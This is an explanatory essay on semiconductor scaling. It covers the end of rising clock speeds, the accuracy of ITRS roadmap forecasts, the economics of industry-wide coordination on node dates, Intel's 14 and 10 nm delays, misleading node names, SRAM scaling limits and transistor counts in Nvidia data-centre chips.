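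Clock speeds stopped rising because of both physics and cost. Leakage kept the voltage from falling further, and cost helped limit how much heat a chip could give off. The 2005 roadmap allowed a high-performance processor 167 watts on 310 square millimetres, or 54 watts per square centimetre, far below the 1,000 that Keyes had cited as possible. Buyers of ordinary computers would not pay for or put up with the cooling needed to reach that higher figure, and by 2007 the industry was planning for at most 200 watts per chip.

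### What the roadmaps forecast

Until 2000 the roadmap's model doubled the clock frequency every generation. The forecast in the 2001 edition was more cautious. Its table, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, has the frequency rising from 1.7 GHz (billion cycles per second) in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, doubling about every three years.

The next editions raised the forecast. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) put the 2007 clock at 9.3 GHz, up from 6.7 GHz in the 2001 edition. Most of the increase came from assuming shorter pipeline stages. The 2001 edition had expected them to get no shorter than 16 gate delays, and lowering that limit to 12 is enough to raise its forecast to 9.0 GHz. After 2007 the stages would stay the same length, so the clock would speed up only as fast as the transistors, by 17 per cent a year, but would still reach 73 GHz in 2020.

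Two years later the industry halved its clock speed figure for 2007. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) started from 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8 per cent a year. A footnote explains that clock speeds had recently slowed and that designers would have to give up speed to keep power below 200 watts. The working group on transistors kept its own target of 17 per cent a year for transistor speed. Transistors could still get faster, but the power limit meant designers could no longer run all of them at full speed.

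The difference between 17 and 8 per cent is large over fifteen years. From 4.7 GHz in 2007,

4.7 × 1.17^15 ≈ 50 GHz, and 4.7 × 1.08^15 ≈ 15 GHz in 2022

The table compares three editions with real desktop processors. All figures are in GHz.

| | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 5.2 | 6.7 | – | – | – |
| 2005 edition | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 73.1 | – |
| 2007 edition | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
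| Fastest Intel desktop chips | 3.8 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The 2005 edition's forecast was 37 per cent too high for that same year. The lowered 2007 forecast was still about two and a half times too high for 2022. Intel's top clock speed rose from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 5.8 GHz in 2022, or 2.4 per cent a year, and its chips reach 5.8 GHz only in short bursts on a few cores. Some server chips ran faster than desktop chips, but Markov puts the whole range at 1 to 6 GHz.

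The roadmap was not the only forecast of higher clock speeds. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz within five years. It gives the growth rate as a doubling every three years, or a factor of 3.2 in five years, so the forecast extends the existing trend. The early industry estimate for the 45 nm node was also 10 GHz, roughly three times what those chips reached.

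### Nickel's review of the roadmaps

Sebastian Nickel later reviewed the ITRS editions from 2001 onwards to find out whether the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds. He did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, where the case had come up in a debate about forecasting from mechanisms versus past trends.

Nickel found that engineers had known about the main causes long before they became critical, and had predicted quite accurately when this would happen. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, and concluded that leakage would be relatively harmless until then. The 1999 roadmap warned that a "red brick wall" might block further progress by 2005. The name came from the red cells that marked requirements with no known solution. The 2001 edition changed the possible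 date to 2003. But Nickel found only warnings that progress might stop, not predictions that it would. People in the industry understood the problem but were uncertain whether anyone would solve it.

That uncertainty was reasonable. Intel did solve one part of the wall, the leakage through the gate oxide. In 1999, an engineer would have seen no known solution to either kind of leakage, but many such problems had been solved before. There was a good reason to treat the two differently, because a thicker insulator made of another material could in principle stop tunnelling, while no material changes kT/e, which governs the other leakage. Predicting a date from this would still have required a judgement about how much heat customers would tolerate.

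The forecasts of clock speed puzzled Nickel more. He noticed that the roadmap's list of reasons why the clock could not keep doubling omitted a limit on total power until 2007, which looked like a strange oversight. But the 2005 edition already recognized the power limit without applying it to the clock. Its list mentions that the need for affordable cooling discourages very short pipeline stages, and elsewhere it warns that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits almost fourfold by 2020. Yet its tables hold the permitted power at 198 watts from 2008 onwards while the clock rises from 11 to 73 GHz.

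One explanation is that the roadmap's clock speeds were targets. Nickel points out that the ITRS calls its figures targets and does not guarantee that anyone will reach them. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented the American industry on the roadmap committee, called the new edition a "proposal" that was "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). Those words suit a set of goals, although he can hardly have meant the near-term clock speeds, which had not changed since the 2003 edition. The clock figures were also maximum values, calculated from the switching speed that the roadmap required of transistors.

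This only partly excuses the figures. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states in its foreword that it "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry", so readers had good reason to take the figures as forecasts. The 2005 document's figure of 5.2 GHz for that year was also of little use as a target, because it was too late to design a chip to meet it.

Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the cuts of 2007 showed a failure to predict the problem or only the end of an ambitious goal. Most explained the technical causes. Only Dennard responded to the question itself, and he declined to judge between "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He added that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" and that Texas Instruments had quit much too early. His reply suggests a motive for high targets. A company that prepares for progress that never comes wastes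 some of its research budget, whereas one that stops preparing too soon may lose its place in the market. If the second mistake does more harm, it is rational to set a target one does not expect to reach, and the published target is then weak evidence of what the people who set it believed.

Nickel's evidence is incomplete because he could not obtain the editions from the 1990s, where any early warning of the problem would have appeared. He knew of the 1999 warning only from later accounts.

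### Several cores instead of a faster one

In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because, as Markov reports, it produced so much heat in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. Intel and its competitors turned to chips with several cores, each a complete processor that can run its own program.

Several slow cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. In a simple model, the highest possible clock frequency is proportional to the voltage. Power is proportional to V² · f, so it rises with the cube of the frequency. Two cores that each run at 79 per cent of the original speed together use about the original power (2 × 0.79³ ≈ 1.0) and can do about 1.6 times the work. Four cores at 63 per cent can do about 2.5 times the work for the same power.

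The gain depends on dividing the work between the cores. A program that has to carry out its steps one after another runs on only one of the two cores, and takes 26 per cent longer than before. If a share p of the work can be split evenly, the time on two cores is

1.26 · (1 − p) + 0.63 · p

times the original, which is an improvement only if p is above 41 per cent. Until 2004 every program ran faster on a new processor without any changes. Afterwards programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit fully.

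The roadmap predicted the move to multicore chips better than it predicted clock speeds. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) assumed several cores per chip from the 130 nm node onwards, with the number doubling every generation. One reason it gave was heat, as extra logic on a larger chip would be of little use because the package could not handle the power. It also cited the cost of designing and checking ever larger cores, and products that manufacturers were already planning. A forecaster could therefore have expected multicore chips without expecting clock speeds to stall.

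By 2011 the number of cores had replaced the clock as the main source of growth in the roadmap's model. For networking chips, the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) assumed 1.4 times as many cores each year and a clock only 5 per cent faster. Over ten years, the number of cores would grow 29-fold and the clock speed 1.6-fold. More cores alone would not be enough within a limit of 30 watts, so the model also included accelerators, which are circuits that do one kind of task. Accelerators can be far more efficient than general-purpose processors because they spend no energy on supporting other tasks. The 2005 edition estimated that they could perform up to 10,000 times as many operations per unit of energy. Markov gives smaller figures, with a 100-fold gain in speed for simulating biological molecules and a 500-fold gain in efficiency for decoding video.

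### Why transistor counts kept rising

The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion and runs at 3.2 GHz. The transistor count grew about 1,360-fold, doubling about every two years, while the clock speed only doubled. According to APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023), the largest single chips of the mid-2020s have some 100 billion transistors. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, argues that the number of transistors could grow for decades only because Dennard scaling kept the heat constant, and that without it, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip. That is right for transistors that all switch at an ever faster clock, but Moore's law does not require them to.

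Smaller transistors were still worth making after 2004 because they were cheaper and used less energy each time they switched. Their lower capacitance saved energy even at the same voltage. Better lithography, new insulators and fin-shaped channels continued to make transistors smaller, and none of these depended on a faster clock. Designers used the additional transistors for more cores, accelerators and memory. Memory suited chips limited by heat because only a small part of it is active at any moment.

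Heat still limits how designers can use the transistors. With voltage and clock speed fixed, power per area rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation, so under a fixed power limit, the share of the chip that can be active at once falls by almost 30 per cent. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Lowering the supply voltage from 1.1 to 0.7 volts, as the 2005 roadmap expected by 2017, cuts switching power by 60 per cent, enough to offset almost three generations of that increase.

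In 2014 Markov wrote that dark silicon would soon cover 99 per cent of a chip. If the voltage never fell again and clock speed kept rising by a factor of 1.4 each generation, the active share of the chip would halve each generation and reach 1 per cent after about seven generations. At a fixed clock speed, it would take almost fourteen generations, or 27 years at two years each. Designers had stopped raising clock speeds ten years earlier, so the longer estimate is more relevant.

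## Industry roadmaps as shared targets

The basic purpose of the roadmaps that overestimated clock speeds was to show hundreds of companies what each had to have ready, and by when. The roadmaps probably helped the industry introduce new process nodes faster in the late 1990s. Some historians and economists also credit them with keeping Moore's law going, or even with making it true, but the evidence does not support these stronger claims. The number of transistors per chip had been doubling for three decades before the first roadmap, and chipmakers often departed from the published dates.

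### Why a new node needs a common date

Along with a better lithography machine, a chipmaker starting a new node needs masks, resists, etching and cleaning equipment, instruments that can measure the smaller features, and software to design the circuits. Other companies make most of these. In the move to 193 nm light, for example, either the resists or the lens materials could have delayed everything else.

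Suppose a node depends on ten suppliers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being ready by a certain date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. For the node to have a 90 per cent chance, each supplier would need a chance of about 99 per cent.

A supplier has to take this into account before investing. As a toy example, let a resist maker spend an amount c to be ready on time, and earn 3c if the other nine suppliers are ready too, but nothing otherwise. If it expects each of the others to be on time with probability q, its expected profit is

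3c · q^9 − c

which is positive only if q is above 0.885. At q = 0.9 the investment is worth making, and at q = 0.8 the resist maker would expect to lose 60 per cent of its money. If all ten suppliers reason in this way, confidence leads them to invest and doubt leads them to wait, and in both cases events prove them right. A credible common date can therefore speed up an industry without changing anyone's costs or technology.

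Before roadmaps, companies set their schedules by Moore's law. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes the law up to the 1980s as a set of self-reinforcing expectations. In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), he argues that companies planned a new memory generation every three years because they expected their rivals to do so, even if a slower schedule would have earned them more. But a rate of doubling gives a resist maker only a date, without specifying how fine a line the resist has to hold or what it may cost.

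### How a roadmap table works

A roadmap fills that gap with tables that list requirements by year, usually for the next fifteen years. The rows below come from the DRAM table in the 2001 international roadmap (ITRS), as reproduced in Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. The third row, calculated from the first two, gives the area of a memory cell, which stores one bit, in squares whose sides are one half-pitch long.

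| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Cell area (square micrometres) | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.0122 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
| Cell area (squares) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Insulator, as equivalent silicon dioxide (nm) | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

The editors coloured each entry in the table white if manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. In the row for memory cell area, yellow began in 2003 and red in 2013, the years in which the number of squares drops. Between 2010 and 2013, finer printing alone would shrink the cell from 0.0122 to about 0.0062 square micrometres. The target was 0.0041, so the industry had twelve years to invent a more compact cell. Chemists likewise had to find a different material for the insulator,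 because a layer of silicon dioxide at the target thickness of 0.22 nm would be thinner than a single atom.

The colours affect where research is most useful. Suppose nine requirements each have a 95 per cent chance of being met and the tenth, marked red, has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of meeting all ten is 32 per cent. Making one of the nine certain would raise that only to 33 per cent. But if three laboratories try independent approaches to the tenth, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent, and the chance of meeting all ten rises to 55 per cent.

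Irei explains that funding was also divided across the fifteen years. Companies paid for the two nearest generations, everyone shared the cost of the next two, and universities, government laboratories and consortia explored the last. Paolo Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel and chaired the ITRS, explained why the industry planned so far ahead in a talk reported in McLellan's *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2017). He said that a new technology needs about ten years of academic research and then several more before manufacturers can use it, and argued that more money buys more people and equipment but hardly shortens that time.

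The committees did not assign work or money, and they did not name preferred solutions, to avoid biasing the search. They also did not address whether anyone would buy the chips. Irei therefore compares the roadmaps to advice from expert consultants rather than to a company's plans for its own research.

The editors often revised these figures. In 2003 they raised the cell area for 2013 to 0.0061 square micrometres, which finer printing could achieve without a more compact cell. They lowered it to 0.0038 in 2009, and the 2013 edition put it at 0.0047. The figures for 2017 changed even more, from 0.0025 in the 2003 edition to 0.0013 in the 2009 edition, and then to 0.00265 in the roadmap published in 2017. The 2003 forecast, made fourteen years ahead, was within 6 percent of that last figure, but the 2009 forecast was only about half of it.

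### From Japan's VLSI programme to the IRDS

Japan was the first to organise chip research on this scale. From 1976 to 1979, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi in a programme on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with more than about 100,000 components. According to Mollick, the government contributed $250 million, or 40 per cent of the cost. The partners concentrated on manufacturing methods, and by 1983 Japanese companies had three quarters of the world market for DRAM.

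In 1987 an advisory board to the US Defense Department reported that American chipmakers were falling behind so fast that it threatened national security. The department agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. SEMATECH admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away NEC even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

SEMATECH began with about thirty planning workshops, which Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, count as the industry's first roadmaps. William Spencer ran SEMATECH in the 1990s, and Thomas Seidel helped to lead the early workshops. The lithography group looked for ways to print 0.35-micrometre features by 1993. It listed X-rays as an option but did not foresee that the 365 nm light already in use would be good enough, and the industry settled on that light only in 1994.

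A government advisory committee then asked whether a crash programme could bring forward a 0.12-micrometre process to 2000, about one generation ahead of the usual schedule. Nearly a hundred specialists met in April 1991 and drew up a plan called MicroTech 2000. (Flamm dates the meeting to 1992, but Spencer was closer to the events.) People in the industry generally thought the faster schedule was technically possible but were less sure that it would pay.

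The committee handed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, whose technology committee Gordon Moore chaired. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to draft a roadmap for the next fifteen years. They also budgeted $4.00 for processing a square centimetre of wafer in 1992 and $3.50 in 2007, with 35 per cent of that for lithography. A maker of lithography machines could work out that its customers would have about $1.23 per square centimetre to spend on lithography in 2007, however fine the lines had become.

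The association published the next edition in 1994 as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Its central assumption was that the number of bits on a memory chip would continue to quadruple every three years. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that the planners kept the old rate by default because they could not agree on how much slower progress would be.

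After another edition in 1997, the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the NTRS became the ITRS in 1998. SEMATECH had also started working with foreign companies in 1995 and had given up its federal subsidy in 1996. The ITRS committees published a full edition every two years until the last one, which forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS and published its first report in 2017.

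By that time, McLellan counted only four companies still building factories for the most advanced logic chips: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. A toolmaker with four possible customers can ask each one what it needs, so a public document probably matters less for coordination than it did when there were dozens.

### Faster nodes in the late 1990s

The best evidence that coordination made a difference is that new nodes began to arrive faster. In 1992, SEMATECH set a goal of shortening the time between nodes from three years to two. Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) reports that the 250 nm node then arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had scheduled. The 1997 roadmap kept the two-year interval for the nodes that followed.

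The table compares the planned dates, from Spencer and Seidel, with Irei's dates for processors made at each node.

| Feature size | MicroTech 2000 plan | 1994 roadmap | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 nm in MicroTech 2000) | 2000 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 100 nm (90 nm for processors) | – | 2007 | May 2004 |
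| 70 nm (65 nm for processors) | – | 2010 | January 2006 |

The dates confirm the acceleration, although they put its start later. By Irei's dating, 250 nm processors arrived in the scheduled year, and the lead over the 1994 roadmap began with the next node and grew to about four years. The intervals range from 20 to 34 months, so the two-year cycle was an average. Part of the lead may come from comparing processors with DRAM, because the 1994 dates refer to the first DRAM shipments. But the 2001 ITRS put DRAM with a half-pitch of 130 nm in 2001, also three years ahead of the 1994 schedule. By 2001 chipmakers were only about a year behind the crash programme that many had considered uneconomic ten years earlier.

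Flamm looked for the effect of the faster nodes in chip prices. The cost of a component is

cost per component = (processing cost per area × area of the chip) / (components per chip)

Each node halves the area of a component. If processing a given area of silicon costs the same, the cost per component also halves. That is a fall of 21 per cent a year if a new node arrives every three years, and 29 per cent if one arrives every two. DRAM designers also packed their cells more tightly, which raises these figures to 30 and 41 per cent.

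Actual prices fell much faster. The table shows Flamm's estimates of the yearly change in quality-adjusted prices, meaning prices for chips with the same capabilities.

| Product | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | −1% | −13% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |

Much of the apparent acceleration in the fall of DRAM prices was catching up, because a burst of demand for personal computers had kept prices high until 1995. From 1991 to 1999 they fell by about 35 per cent a year, not much more than the 30 per cent that Flamm found for the two decades before 1995. The roadmap also did not predict the collapse after 1995. Its target for the cost of a bit fell 2.4-fold between 1995 and 1998, while the price of DRAM fell tenfold at Flamm's rate for those years.

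Diodes and thyristors, in the two bottom rows, are simple parts that gain little from a new node, yet their prices also began to fall about 12 percentage points a year faster after 1995. Something other than finer lines must have been pushing down prices throughout the industry. The obvious candidate is stronger competition, since Korean companies had become major producers by then and Taiwanese ones were growing quickly. Weaker demand may also have contributed.

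In the early 1990s a microprocessor of given quality kept 60 per cent of its price from one year to the next. In the late 1990s it kept only 38 per cent, or 0.64 times as much. Moving from three-year to two-year nodes accounts for a factor of roughly 0.89, and the general pressure visible in diodes and thyristors for roughly another 0.87 or 0.88. Together these factors give 0.78, a little over half of the change on a logarithmic scale. Better designs and lower profit margins could explain the rest.

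Flamm reached a similar judgement by a different method. He attributed about half of the fall in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the faster introduction of new nodes. This faster pace would therefore explain 8 to 17 per cent of the total fall, a share he called significant but not predominant. He expected the share to grow once clock speeds had stalled, because cheaper transistors would then be the main improvement left.

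Even that part was not all due to the roadmaps. Chipmakers under pressure from Korea and Taiwan had good reason to hurry anyway, and Flamm thought it might be impossible to separate the effect of planning from the effect of just announcing an ambitious date. He was not a neutral observer, since as a government official he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. But his estimates are modest, and he acknowledged the role of competition.

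The consortium may also have been less useful than its budget suggests. Gargini recalled that SEMATECH's members held back because they worried about helping their competitors. Intel took its work on the hafnium-based insulator to imec, which had it working by 2007, while SEMATECH did not. This is one Intel executive's account, but if it is right, companies could agree on what they needed and by when, and still not want to develop it together.

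### Japanese rivals and the 64-kilobit memory

Mollick gives competition the main role. In his account, Japanese companies enforced the pace of Moore's law from about 1980, more than ten years before the first national roadmap.

His main example is the 64-kilobit DRAM. Most American companies tried to get ahead on the next generation by building in new techniques they would need for 256 kilobits. These caused unexpected problems, and almost every American design was late. Japanese companies instead improved their existing 16-kilobit designs while working on more advanced versions. They reached the market almost two years before most of their American rivals. Only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips quickly at enormous cost.

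A company that was late with a new generation of memory chips could not easily recover. The cost of making a memory chip falls steeply as production grows, so the first companies to sell a new generation could soon cut their prices. A latecomer had to match those prices while its own costs were still high. Moving faster than the usual pace was also risky, as the American companies had found, because an ambitious design was more likely to be late.

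Mollick argues that in earlier years the whole generation of chips would have been delayed, because the few companies able to make the chip would all have been late. With components doubling every two years, a two-year delay would have left the largest memory chips with half as many components as the trend implied. Competition between countries made such a delay less likely, because companies in different countries tended to choose different designs and did not all run into the same problem.

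This explains well why the industry did not fall behind, but it is less clear that it explains the rate. Flamm's figures show DRAM prices falling by about 40 per cent a year from 1975 to 1985, when Japanese companies were entering the market, and by only 20 per cent a year over the next nine years, a time of trade disputes and government intervention. Yet new memory generations typically arrived every three years in both periods. Changes in competition evidently had a strong effect on prices but hardly any on the timing of new generations. The 64-kilobit chip is also a single case, and nobody can know how long American companies would have delayed it without foreign competitors.

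### Intel's part in the roadmaps

The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that the shared targets served Intel in particular. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and outcompete other companies. Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and later established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace for everyone. In Lécuyer's view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

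The roadmaps' leadership fits this account. Moore was chairman of Intel when he led the 1992 workshop, and Gargini was at Intel for much of his time as chair of the ITRS. A fast pace also suited large companies. Irei points out that only the biggest chipmakers could afford to invest billions of dollars every three years, and that many others had to stop upgrading their factories.

Intel was one of many companies involved in the roadmaps. The leaders of SEMATECH's first workshops came mostly from IBM, AT&T, Motorola, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor, and a Motorola manager chaired the group that coordinated the 1994 roadmap. The federal government paid for much of the early work because it was worried about Japan. The roadmaps also helped other chipmakers by encouraging toolmakers to develop machines that any chipmaker could buy. By Irei's account, TSMC started in 1987 with processes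 two generations behind the best and had caught up about ten years later.

Lécuyer's explanation is compatible with the coordination argument, because suppliers needed a common date and Intel had the most to gain from an early one. But it explains the trend itself less well. In 2005 Moore told Mollick that he did not think anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast or paid it any attention. Moore may have been too modest, but if he was right, the law became a tool for managing other companies only after it had held for many years.

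### How far the forecast made itself true

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that a technological trend can last partly because engineers and investors believe it will, since they put their effort where they expect progress. Robert Schaller, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the ITRS, described Moore's observation as a driving force of the industry and the roadmaps as "organized innovation". The example of the ten suppliers shows that such an effect is possible, but not how much of Moore's law it explains.

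The roadmaps cannot explain how the trend began, since the number of components on a chip had already doubled about fifteen times by 1975 and kept growing for seventeen more years before the 1992 workshop. Flamm suggests that informal expectations may have helped from the late 1970s, but companies formed those expectations because they had already seen the trend.

The industry also missed some of the roadmaps' targets. The committees that scheduled finer lines also scheduled much faster clocks, but clock speeds hardly rose. In the 1994 roadmap, the forecast for feature size proved years too cautious, but the same table gave 16 gigabits per memory chip in 2007, when the largest DRAM chips on sale held about two. The obstacle was chip size rather than line width. With the cell area listed in the 2007 ITRS, 0.0277 square micrometres, 16 gigabits would have filled 476 square millimetres before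 any other circuits were added. The 1992 roadmap had expected DRAM chips to grow to 1,000 square millimetres by then, but manufacturers did not want to make such large and expensive chips.

Not all the targets in these rows were met, so belief in a published target was not enough. The toy calculation suggests why. A common date helps when every supplier could do its part and is only waiting for the others, but confidence does not reduce a transistor's leakage current or make customers pay for a larger chip.

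Chipmakers were just as ready to ignore a roadmap that was too slow. Flamm worried that companies that negotiate a common pace could agree to slow down together. American law had given research consortia such as SEMATECH partial immunity from antitrust rules, and slower nodes would have saved every chipmaker money. But a company that slowed down first would gain nothing if the others followed and might lose its market if they did not. The 1999 roadmap proposed a return to a longer cycle, but manufacturers introduced the 130 nm node in 2001, two years after the 180 nm node.

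## The slowdown since about 2010

Intel had long promoted a new node every two years but fell far behind that schedule in the 2010s. Across the industry, transistor density has since grown more slowly than Moore's law requires, and the cost of a transistor has fallen more slowly too. But the number of transistors in the largest products has nearly kept pace, because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package.

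### Intel's delays at 14 and 10 nm

Intel began selling 22 nm processors in the spring of 2012 and planned to have 14 nm ones ready at the end of 2013. Too many of the early chips were defective, and the first products didn't reach buyers until late 2014. The 10 nm process was originally due in about 2016, but in July 2015 Intel postponed it to the second half of 2017. It shipped a small number of chips in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019.

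For its 10 nm process, Intel wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, whereas a normal generation doubles the number. EUV lithography was not ready, so the company had to make the finest layers in four or more passes with 193 nm light, and each pass added errors. American memory makers had lost time in much the same way on the 64-kilobit DRAM, by packing too many new techniques into one generation.

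By Intel's own figures, density rose from 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre at 22 nm to 37.5 million at 14 nm and 100.8 million at 10 nm. This 6.6-fold increase, or 2.7 doublings, took a little over seven years, so density doubled about every 2.7 years. If Intel had met its revised date of 2017 for 10 nm, the increase would have taken about five and a half years, and the larger step in density would have made up for the longer wait, keeping the doubling time at about two years.

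Other companies slowed less than Intel between 2012 and 2018. TSMC started volume production of its 7 nm process in 2018, at roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre. From Intel's 22 nm process in 2012 to the best process available from any company in 2018, density doubled about every 2.3 years.

### Transistor counts on processors

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, has compiled a database of processors with colleagues at MIT, including graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI. MIT released it on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026). In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His graph shows the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's processors from 1975 to 2025, a line fitted to the whole period, and a second line that doubles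 every two years. The geometric mean tracks the typical processor, whereas Moore plotted the most complex chips. A single line through fifty years also gives only an average rate, so the slowdown has to be dated from the yearly means.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of processors, found no clear break. It estimates a doubling time of 2.12 years for 1970 to 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.05 to 2.20. Splitting the list at its median year gives 2.08 years for the earlier chips and 2.44 for the later ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). But the later chips are so varied that the test could easily miss a real slowdown. The fitted line explains 88 per cent of the variation among the earlier chips and only 35 per cent among the later ones, partly because the list now includes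 both phone chips and server processors built from many pieces. If the doubling time really is 2.44 years, ten years bring a 17-fold increase, compared with 32-fold if it is two years.

The apparent size of the slowdown depends on the choice of company as much as on the statistics. A chart by the computer architect Hennessy (2020) shows Intel's processors behind Moore's law by a factor of ten, or 6.6 years at a two-year doubling. Yet Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion transistors, about three quarters of the 75 billion that a two-year doubling from Intel's first processor would give for that year. Apple reached that number partly by making a large chip that includes a graphics processor, so the comparison is little help in judging density.

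### What a node name hides

Node names make density appear to grow faster than it does. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7" and the 7 nm process it was developing "Intel 4". Intel had a reason, since its 10 nm chips were about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm chips. TSMC had earlier used the name "16 nm" for a process with new fin-shaped transistors but the same wire spacing as its 20 nm process.

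The Belgian research centre imec publishes a roadmap whose node names run from N2, for 2 nanometres, to A2, for 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres). If these were real lengths, density would increase by a factor of (2/0.3)², or about 44, between N2 and A3, the last node before A2. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) calls the names marketing and lists the dimensions that determine density.

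Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that fit together in rows. The width of a cell depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height depends on how many wires run across it and how far apart they are. At N2 the gate pitch is 48 nm, and a cell has room for six wires at 22 nm each, so it is 132 nm high. At A3 the gate pitch is 39 nm and the height about 50 nm. The area per gate falls from 48 × 132, or 6,336 square nanometres, to 39 × 50, or about 1,950. Density therefore rises by a factor of 3.2, less than a tenth of the increase that would be expected if the names were actual dimensions.

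### Why memory cells shrink less than logic

Even the density of logic cells overstates the gain for a whole chip, because much of a modern processor is memory. SRAM, a fast memory made from the same transistors as the logic, holds the data the processor will use soonest. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop of two switches that hold each other in opposite states, and the other two connect the loop to outside wires.

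TSMC's 3 nm process, in volume production since late 2022, packs logic about 60 per cent more densely than its 5 nm process. But the SRAM cell shrank by only 5 per cent in the first version of the 3 nm process and did not shrink in the second. SRAM density rose again at 2 nm, by a little over a tenth.

Logic designers had saved much of their space by using fewer fins per transistor and fewer wires across each cell. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor and a hand-optimised layout, so there was little left to remove. Moore had made the same argument about charge-coupled memory in 1975.

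SRAM is also unusually sensitive to random differences between transistors. The two halves of the loop have to match, or the cell may lose its bit when the processor reads it. The typical difference in threshold voltage is proportional to

1 / √(W · L)

where W is the width and L the length of the channel. Halving the area of a transistor therefore increases the mismatch by a factor of 1.4. A processor with 100 megabytes of SRAM has 800 million cells, so designers must guard against mismatches that occur only once in a billion cells.

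Suppose logic and memory each take up half of a chip. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and memory does not shrink, the same circuits need

0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81

of the old area. The chip as a whole is then only 1.23 times as dense, and memory fills 62 per cent of it, so the next improvement in logic will help even less. However small the logic became, the density of the whole chip could never double.

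### Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2016 to 2026

A chipmaker can add transistors without raising density by using more silicon. A single piece of silicon, called a die, cannot be larger than the area a lithography machine exposes at once, which is 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres). Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for AI, came close to that limit in 2017. Since 2024 its largest products have joined two dies so closely that software treats them as one processor.

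The transistor counts below come from Nvidia's architecture papers and product announcements, and exclude the separate memory chips in the package. Nvidia also gives the area of the single-die chips. It describes the dies of the B200 and Rubin as about as large as a machine can print, so the table assumes 858 square millimetres per die.

| Chip | Announced | Process | Transistors | Silicon area (mm²) | Density (million per mm²) |
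|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 610 | 25 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 815 | 26 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 billion | 814 | 98 |
| B200, two dies | 2024 | 4 nm | 208 billion | about 1,700 | about 120 |
| Rubin, two dies | 2026 | 3 nm | 336 billion | about 1,700 | about 200 |

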